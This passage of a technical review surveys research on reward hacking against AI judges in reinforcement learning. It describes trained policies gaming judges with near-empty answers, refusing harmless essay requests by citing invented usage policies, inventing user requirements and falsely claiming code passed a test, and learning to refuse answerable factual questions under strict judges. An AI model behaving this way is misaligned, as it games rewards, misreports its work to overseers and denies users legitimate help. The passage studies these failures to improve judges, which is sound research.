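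During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with only the same short heading, the kind a student might write before working through a problem. Most of the other responses were a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90 percent of all the responses as correct.

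Judged by reward alone, the policy would have looked nearly perfect. The collapse was visible in the length of the responses, which most developers already log, so this kind of hacking is easy to notice once it has happened.

To see whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six short openers in four languages. They paired each response with about 18,000 questions from five test sets and gave the pairs to ten existing judges. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a mistake. They could therefore measure the *false-positive rate*, here the share of questions on which a judge accepts such a response, without a reference judge.

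The table compares these rates with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of how well judges check ordinary answers against a reference. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
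| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty ones more than four times as often. On GSM8K, GPT-4o still accepted a blank space 35.9 percent of the time and a lone colon 24.4 percent. Its highest rate, 53.6 percent, was for a sentence that promised a solution.

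The rates also depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7 percent of problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but never on a set of general-knowledge questions. Testing it only on the general-knowledge questions would have missed this weakness.

### Why capable judges accepted empty answers

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty responses, but its verdicts agreed so little with people's that it was useless as a judge. False positives rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

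Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. Since those two agree, the verdict would be "yes" whatever the policy wrote. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 88 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 79 to 3 percent on MATH. It fell only from 62 to 50 percent on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so the explanation is incomplete. Judges also often need the question to tell whether two differently worded open-ended answers mean the same thing.

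This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that a judge made far fewer mistakes when it had to write down its own answer first. But Zhou's judge had no reference answer, so its own solution gave it something to check the policy's answer against. A judge that already has the reference gains less from solving the problem, and may compare the wrong two answers instead of checking the policy's answer against the reference.

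Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't solve the problem either. This cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled on general-knowledge questions from 51 to 5 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rate on GSM8K from 13 to 88 percent. Blocking the known openers would not be enough, because GPT-4o also accepted phrases that resembled them.

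### Training a judge on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by training judges on examples of it. They used 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had released with *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it as wrong. Such a sentence usually restates the task and describes what the solution will do. After checking that none of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

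| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned with the 20,000 truncated answers as well | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary grading examples accounted for most of the improvement. The truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases, without making the judge noticeably harsher on ordinary answers. The method also generalized, since training on long English sentences taught the judge to reject lone punctuation marks and openers in other languages.

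However, Zhao and colleagues report no reinforcement learning with the repaired judge. In their tests, it rejected the ten responses they wrote, but training against it would push a policy toward whatever it still accepts. They mention one possibility they did not test, wording that normally comes at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

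A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant response, including near-empty openers like the ones above. Their measure, *exposure*, is the number of rewarded responses of one kind to expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes this kind × how often the judge accepts it

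Their runs had 256 responses per step. If the policy writes a certain opener in 2 percent of responses and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If the policy writes a certain symbol in only 0.5 percent of responses and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The formula predicts that the policy will exploit the opener first, although the symbol is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

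The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such responses by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in about 175,000, and policies without special preparation exploited nothing within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy beforehand to write each kind at a chosen rate. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of response with the highest exposure. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

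Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, it no longer scores above the group's average, and another trick that the judge accepts more often can replace it, as happened in several runs.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard questions, which the policy initially answered correctly about 17 percent of the time. This is because GRPO's normalization gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. A trick that the judge accepts has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only rewarded response among eight, but about 0.5 if six of the eight are rewarded. A judge's weaknesses therefore matter most on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

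Every first exploit in the main runs was a kind of response with an exposure of at least 1.92. Roughly, a policy would reach that level against the unrepaired Qwen2.5-72B by writing the most successful opener in fewer than 1 in 100 responses. Against the repaired 7B judge, it would have to write the most successful test response about a quarter of the time. The threshold comes from one small policy and may differ elsewhere, but it suggests that lowering a judge's false-positive rate helps even if the rate doesn't reach zero.

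### Judges that reason before they score

Empty responses fool a judge that compares answers carelessly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that reasons about each answer is harder to fool. They used requests that have no single correct answer, such as requests for essays and advice.

Their design follows Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It reasoned at length about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

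The *non-reasoning judges*, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The *reasoning judges*, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's. This step mainly taught them to stop producing malformed output, which had affected 5 to 10 percent of their verdicts.

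Liu and colleagues trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge overoptimized. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the reference judge's score rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

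With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising for all three policies. The reference judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Since the two scores did not diverge, these runs would normally count as a success. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, but less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

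### Refusals with top marks

Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge replied that platform rules did not allow it to write essays. It marked the end of its response, then added a note saying that the refusal was correct and well explained. It went on to give the text of a supposed usage policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for, and repeated that the response was right.

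The reference judge gave this answer a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the essay was forbidden, and stated that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the trained model used the same approach in all of them.

After seeing similar outputs in preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had already put markers around the answer and told the judge to give a very low score to anything written to manipulate it. When they found the invented policies, they revised the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

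The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge used for Arena-Hard-V2. This newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark differs from the training setup in its prompts and its use of pairwise comparisons. On the creative writing part, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and GPT-4.1 itself at 78.6. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 36.4.

The reference score was therefore rising because the policy was fooling the reference judge. Zhou's wrong solutions were a milder example, since they became more convincing to judges from other model families. Studies that measure exploitation as disagreement with a stronger judge will miss any trick that fools both judges.

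This also limits what we can conclude from runs where a strong training judge and a reference panel stay in close agreement, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Nothing suggests that their policies invented rules, and judges without a rubric did notice faults in the answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues report results only up to about step 450, while Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to find their most effective strategies. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the training setups differ.

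Counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed the Llama policy, and so would reading a few of its answers. The sudden acceleration after hundreds of steps of slow progress was another reason to check, because a policy's writing rarely improves that much so quickly.

There is less evidence for the other policies, since all the example outputs in the study come from Llama policies. The Qwen policies also received high scores from the reference judge but did much worse than the Llama policies on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. The Qwen policies may have learned tricks that transfer less well, or they may have partly improved.

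### Inventing the user's requirements

Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. An answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. This requires judging 28 pairs for each prompt instead of 8 single answers, and training took about six times as long. As with single-answer scoring, the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge overoptimized, and the one trained with a reasoning judge earned high scores from the reference judge.

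When a user asked for a short program that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, this policy supplied one, then added an altered version of the user's request with strict demands about headings, wording and the final word. It repeated the program in exactly that format, then added dozens of lines marking the end of the text and several statements that the answer met every requirement.

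GPT-4.1 listed the invented demands as the user's own and marked down the competing answer, which had explained its program properly, for ignoring them. The winning program probably doesn't run, because it appears to call a screenshot function that its video library doesn't have. The winning answer nevertheless claimed the program had passed a test.

In the next table, each score is the percentage of comparisons won on Arena-Hard-V2 after a correction for length and formatting.

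| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, judge comparing pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, judge scoring single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

The policy that refused requests did much worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly about programming and mathematics. The policy that invented requirements did well on both parts, perhaps because it gave the judge something that looked like an answer. Without the style correction, its scores were 99.2 and 97.2 percent, the highest of any model in the comparison. Readers should be suspicious when an 8-billion-parameter model nearly matches or beats the best commercial systems, but they might not suspect a model from a leading laboratory with the same scores.

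### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges were trained to find out why the reference score rose with some judges and fell with others. They also measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 ordinary answers, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

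| Training judge | Size | Agreement | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, with rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, distilled | 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Non-reasoning | 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, without distillation | 8B | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 8B | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
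| Reasoning, distilled | 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, without distillation | 4B | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, distilled from short reasoning | 8B | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium-length reasoning |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policy still overoptimized against it. GPT-OSS-120B had written a separate rubric for each prompt, and the judge used these both during its own training and when it graded the policy. The distilled 4B judge had lower agreement than the plain 14B judge, but the reference score kept rising when it was the judge. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement and produced opposite results.

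Judges that had not seen the reference judge's reasoning failed in the same way as non-reasoning judges. Among judges that had seen it, those that reasoned longer generally produced policies with higher scores from the reference judge. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens at the three levels of effort.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and that judges may need supervision on how they reach a verdict as well as on the verdict itself. But since high reference scores came partly from deception, these results don't show that distilled judges are better at judging. They may only be closer copies of the reference judge, with the same weaknesses, so that exploits a policy learns against the copy also work on the original. The success with GPT-4.1, which played no part in the distillation, suggests that some of these weaknesses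 are common among language models.

### Why agreement on a fixed test says little about training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a different reference judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and found that reasoning had the opposite effect. They trained policies to write stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit votes, that gave its verdict without reasoning. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned first and some that answered directly. Each policy repeatedly wrote two new stories for a prompt, the training judge picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice.

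The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with direct judges reached higher Elo ratings, which summarize the results of many pairwise comparisons, from the reference judge. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had dropped to 501.

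Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. Reinforcement learning raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60 to 83 percent, but some intermediate checkpoints trained better policies than the final one. At step 460, even the policy trained with the original judge scored higher, at 542, than the one trained with the final judge, although its peak had been lower.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the method that also failed at Meta. In both studies, the most successful judges had learned to imitate how the reference judge produced its verdicts, which involved reasoning in only one of the studies. If that resemblance matters more than reasoning, neither study can show which kind of judge would train the policy that people prefer. Raychev and colleagues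 express a similar reservation about their reference judge, and a limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

Even where researchers can check answers objectively, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check mathematics with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9 versus 93.3 percent), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard questions and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge much more likely to accept certain empty responses, which rarely occur in a normal accuracy test but can become common during policy training.

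GRPO also needs a judge that distinguishes between a policy's answers, which even an accurate judge may not do. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from late in training. Their 8-billion-parameter classifier, which had done well on the fixed test, gave almost the same reward to every answer in each group. The smaller classifier they used to train their best policy still distinguished between the answers.

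In their study of judgment quality, Zhang and colleagues measure tied rewards by the share of answer pairs in a group that receive equal rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If four answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, half of the six pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the group because one reward differs. Both measures take little compute and can be calculated before a long run. They can be used to check whether a judge provides a usable signal, but not whether that signal is correct.

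Testing a judge on the policy's own answers should be more informative, as Wang's AUC results suggest, if testing continues as the answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with a judge trained to give realistic probabilities that an answer is correct. It checked the judge's rewards against an answer key for all 25,600 answers that a small Qwen3 policy wrote during each run. The judge's probabilities were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards.

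In this study, training against an AI judge produced no visible exploitation. However, the runs were short, with a third as many answers as Lyu and colleagues' runs, and the study had an answer key, which open-ended tasks lack.

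## Whether several judges resist longer than one

A policy trained against one judge only has to exploit that judge's weaknesses. In a *judge ensemble*, several judges grade every answer and the developer combines their verdicts into one reward, so a trick has to work on most or all of them. Suppose each of five judges independently accepts a tenth of bad answers. About 0.9 percent of bad answers will then be accepted by at least three judges, and only one in 100,000 by all five.

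Real judges make correlated errors. The wrong solutions in Zhou's experiment became more convincing to judges from two other model families, and the invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' study worked on GPT-4.1 as well as on the reference judge. An ensemble helps less the more its members' errors overlap.

### How correlated errors limit an average

If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of m judges has an error variance of

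s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

The formula comes from adding the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances, where each covariance is r·s², and dividing by m². Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below r·s². The table gives the variance in units of s².

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
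| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

If the errors of m judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about one and a half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No way of combining the nine verdicts could have corrected those items, because no judge had the right answer.

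### Mean, minimum and majority vote

The three usual ways of combining judges' verdicts fail in different circumstances. In the invented example below, five judges score three answers between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a vote to accept.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Votes to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, but one judge dislikes it | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 4 of 5 |
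| Trick that fools two judges | 1.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Trick that fools all five | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 5 of 5 |

The mean ranks the sound answer only slightly above the first trick. If the scores had no upper limit, as with learned reward models, one badly fooled judge could reverse that order. The minimum ranks the trick higher, because a single harsh judge can sink a good answer. The majority vote ranks the two correctly but discards the size of each score, so more answers in a GRPO group will tie. All three methods rank the trick that fools every judge above the sound answer.

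Using the lowest score among the judges is the strictest defence against accepting bad answers, but it also rejects more good ones. If each of five judges independently rejects 10 percent of good answers, using the lowest score rejects 41 percent of them, while a majority vote rejects 0.9 percent.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared averaging with voting on verdicts from reworded versions of a judge's prompt. On three datasets, the average verdict correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, and the most common verdict at 0.44 to 0.47. The correlation was highest, at 0.55 to 0.63, in cases where more than half of the verdicts agreed, but this leaves out the hard cases. Like Bai and colleagues' sampling among principles, rewording a prompt averages out the effects of phrasing but not the model's own biases.

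*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a vote is safe against small changes to its input when more than half of the judges agree on a verdict and each of them would keep it under any such change. A policy in training can make large changes to its answers, however, so judges that meet this condition may still fail later.

### Ensembles of learned reward models

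The first experiments used learned reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. Five much smaller proxies, most often with 44 million parameters, learned from its labels. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The proxies had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

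The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third lowers the reward for an answer that only one proxy scores highly. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats) and using PPO for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

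The spread of scores within the ensemble suggests why. When the policy was trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about two and a half times, as we would expect if training favored answers that some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 percent. Adding a fifth proxy to the first four brought little further benefit.

These results suggested that ensembles nearly solve the problem, at least for best-of-n. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used labels from human raters. They suspected that models that share their early training would also share errors. To test this, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave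 25 reward models per task and size. A *finetune ensemble* combines five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and a *pretrain ensemble* combines five that were each fine-tuned from a different pretrained model.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed much more on optimized answers. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidates, they picked different ones more than half the time. The answers a reward model rated highest also scored much lower with models from other pretraining runs than with models from the same run.

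The pretrain ensembles did best. In best-of-n sampling of summaries with the largest proxies, a still larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the starting policy 90 percent of the time for a pretrain ensemble, 87.3 percent for a finetune ensemble and 85.3 percent for a single model. Combining scores by mean, median or a variance-based rule made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top. The minimum was worse overall. Taking the minimum also makes sense only if the models' scores share a scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how they compare, so the researchers had to add a term to the training loss that kept the scores near zero.

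Reinforcement learning still produced reward hacking, most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles. PaLM 2, prompted as a separate judge, detected more of it than the larger reward model did. That reward model was trained on the same human labels as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that persisted when policies were trained against the pretrain ensemble. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8 percent of both the answers human raters preferred and those they rejected, but about half of the policy's answers after training. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied twice as much text from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Policies trained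 on individual members of the ensemble showed the same tendencies, so combining the members gave no protection. The researchers suggest that disagreement between reward models helps with borderline answers, but that the models can make the same mistake on answers far from their training data, which optimization leads the policy to produce.

The two studies can largely be reconciled because they involve different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues added random label noise, which five seeds can partly average out, and a policy can't easily exploit an error that only one proxy makes. But a preference for long summaries comes from the data and the task, so every proxy learns it.

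### Four judges on grade-school mathematics

Prompted judges from different developers should be more diverse than reward models that differ only by seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on GSM8K. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved a problem, and a judge that didn't see the correct answer was asked whether the solution was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". In the first experiments, the policy judged its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the correct answers.

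When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning became formulaic. Its outputs repeated the final answer many times or contained assertions that no other conclusion was logically possible.

They then added three fixed judges (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) to the policy's own verdict and averaged the four log probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward rose, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

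This is stronger evidence that the judges share weaknesses than the failure of an ordinary average, because averaging logarithms penalizes disagreement heavily. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31, so a trick that fooled three judges but not the fourth would have gained little.

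The choice of judges weakens the test somewhat. One of the four was the policy itself, so it changed during training, and training against SmolLM3 alone had already led to declining accuracy. All four were small, and a panel of stronger judges might have resisted overoptimization for longer.

Giving the judge a few correct answers worked better than adding judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the answers to 10 percent of the training problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it saw 1 percent. This is surprising, because a trick would still succeed on the other 99 percent. The reason may be that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives a solution. A judge that knows the answer can give a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2, while solutions that fool the judge all score close to 0. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide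 by the spread of scores in each group, as GRPO normally does, so the rare problems with large differences in reward could have had an outsized influence on training.

### A doubt that five judges shared

Wrongly accepted answers drove the collapse on GSM8K, but judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that this can do serious harm too. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer scored 0 and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept. Each of the 814 runs used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions.

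The judges were five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each received the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and output a probability that the answer was correct. By default, the judges accepted any answer they rated above 0.5. With the Qwen judge at this setting, the policies learned to answer every question, including those they got wrong. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold, in the strictest case until the judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers.

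At that setting, the Qwen judge required a probability of about 0.98 to accept an answer. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, and so rejected it. The judges were generally slightly less confident about former states than about present-day countries, which led to a large difference in verdicts.

To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" when asked for 98 percent of those 187, including the capitals of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still answered nearly all the questions about present-day states. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent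 of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of the answers.

Only a few training examples caused this. Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly answered twelve about former states, and the Qwen judge had rejected eleven of Llama's twelve answers. To test whether these twelve were decisive, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. The list copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, except on the twelve answers, whose verdicts they set by hand. They also ran a more lenient version, based on the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

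| Of the twelve correct answers, rejected | Capitals refused, Qwen policy | Capitals refused, Llama policy | Capitals refused, Llama policy, lenient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% | not run |
| 8 | 81% | 91% | not run |
| 12 | 76% | 97% | 90% |

The percentages are averages of two runs, or three in the lenient version. Individual runs varied a lot when the list rejected none of the twelve (9 and 54 percent for Llama). But in every setting, each run where the list rejected all twelve had a higher refusal rate than any run where it rejected none.

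The policies also refused questions whose answers their own judges would have accepted. Llama refused between 62 and 95 percent of such questions about the capitals of former states, depending on the judge. A policy has no access to the judge's probabilities on new questions, but it can recognise the kind of question, and it had learned that declining to answer this kind earned a higher reward.

### Why the majority vote did not help

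Yue and Vance then trained policies on a *jury* of all five judges, which accepted an answer if at least three did. They adjusted the thresholds so that the jury also accepted 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers. The jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. Its AUC was 0.96 for Qwen's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 for Llama's, compared with 0.82 to 0.87. Yet it rejected eleven of the twelve decisive answers from Qwen and ten from Llama. After training, Qwen refused to name 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95 percent.

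Part of the reason is the low acceptance rate. About 83 percent of Llama's answers to these questions were right before training, so any grader that accepts only 35 percent of them must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58 percent, of the right ones. At that acceptance rate, the choice of judges can change which right answers are rejected but can't lower this minimum.

The judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. Of the correct answers that one judge rejected, at least two of three others also rejected 76 to 83 percent for Qwen and 79 to 88 percent for Llama. Some overlap is inevitable at such strict thresholds, and independent judges with the same rejection rates would have overlapped on about 45 percent for Qwen and 63 percent for Llama. The rest of the overlap arose because the judges, although they came from different laboratories, tended to give low scores to the same correct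 answers.

Strictness also explains some of the refusals. The researchers trained comparison policies on the answer key but rejected right answers at random, at rates that made these policies say "I don't know" about as often as the jury-trained ones. The comparison policies refused 19 percent (Qwen) and 50 percent (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states, well below the jury-trained policies' 85 and 95 percent.

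A jury might do better if the developer used its greater accuracy to accept more right answers. At a looser threshold, the jury accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did when they accepted half of all answers, but it rejected fewer right ones: 16 percent of Qwen's, compared with 26 to 29 percent for the single judges, and 30 percent of Llama's, compared with 41 to 43 percent. It also rejected two of Qwen's twelve decisive answers and four of Llama's, while the single judges rejected between four and eight. Yue and Vance did not train with this looser jury. Policies trained with single judges that rejected four to six of the twelve lost anywhere from 5 to 65 percent of the category, so a looser jury might have prevented much of the damage or very little.

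All of this harm came from wrongly rejected answers. Wrongly accepted answers had little effect on other questions, because the policy had memorised them individually. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Wrong acceptances did affect other questions when they rewarded a style. In all eight runs, policies rewarded for long wrong answers also wrote long answers to new questions.

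Wrong rejections usually only slow learning, but here the policy could also earn reward without answering. A similar problem could arise wherever a refusal or a vague reply earns more than a rejected answer. It would be easy to overlook, because the policies trained with strict judges refused about as many questions they could have answered as the random-rejection policies did (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 new questions), though the two groups differed in which questions they refused.

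Yue and Vance got better results by replacing the judges with a vote among the policy's own answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, training rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and refused only 9 percent (Qwen) and 11 percent (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The method depends on the policy's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy. On one data set where Qwen was overconfident, policies trained on the vote scored 3.4 points below those trained on the answer key until Yue and Vance required more samples to agree.

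The experiments cover only short factual questions, and the researchers don't know whether whole categories would disappear from longer answers in the same way. One attempt with a refusal task didn't settle the question, because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated on particular categories.

### What disagreement leaves out

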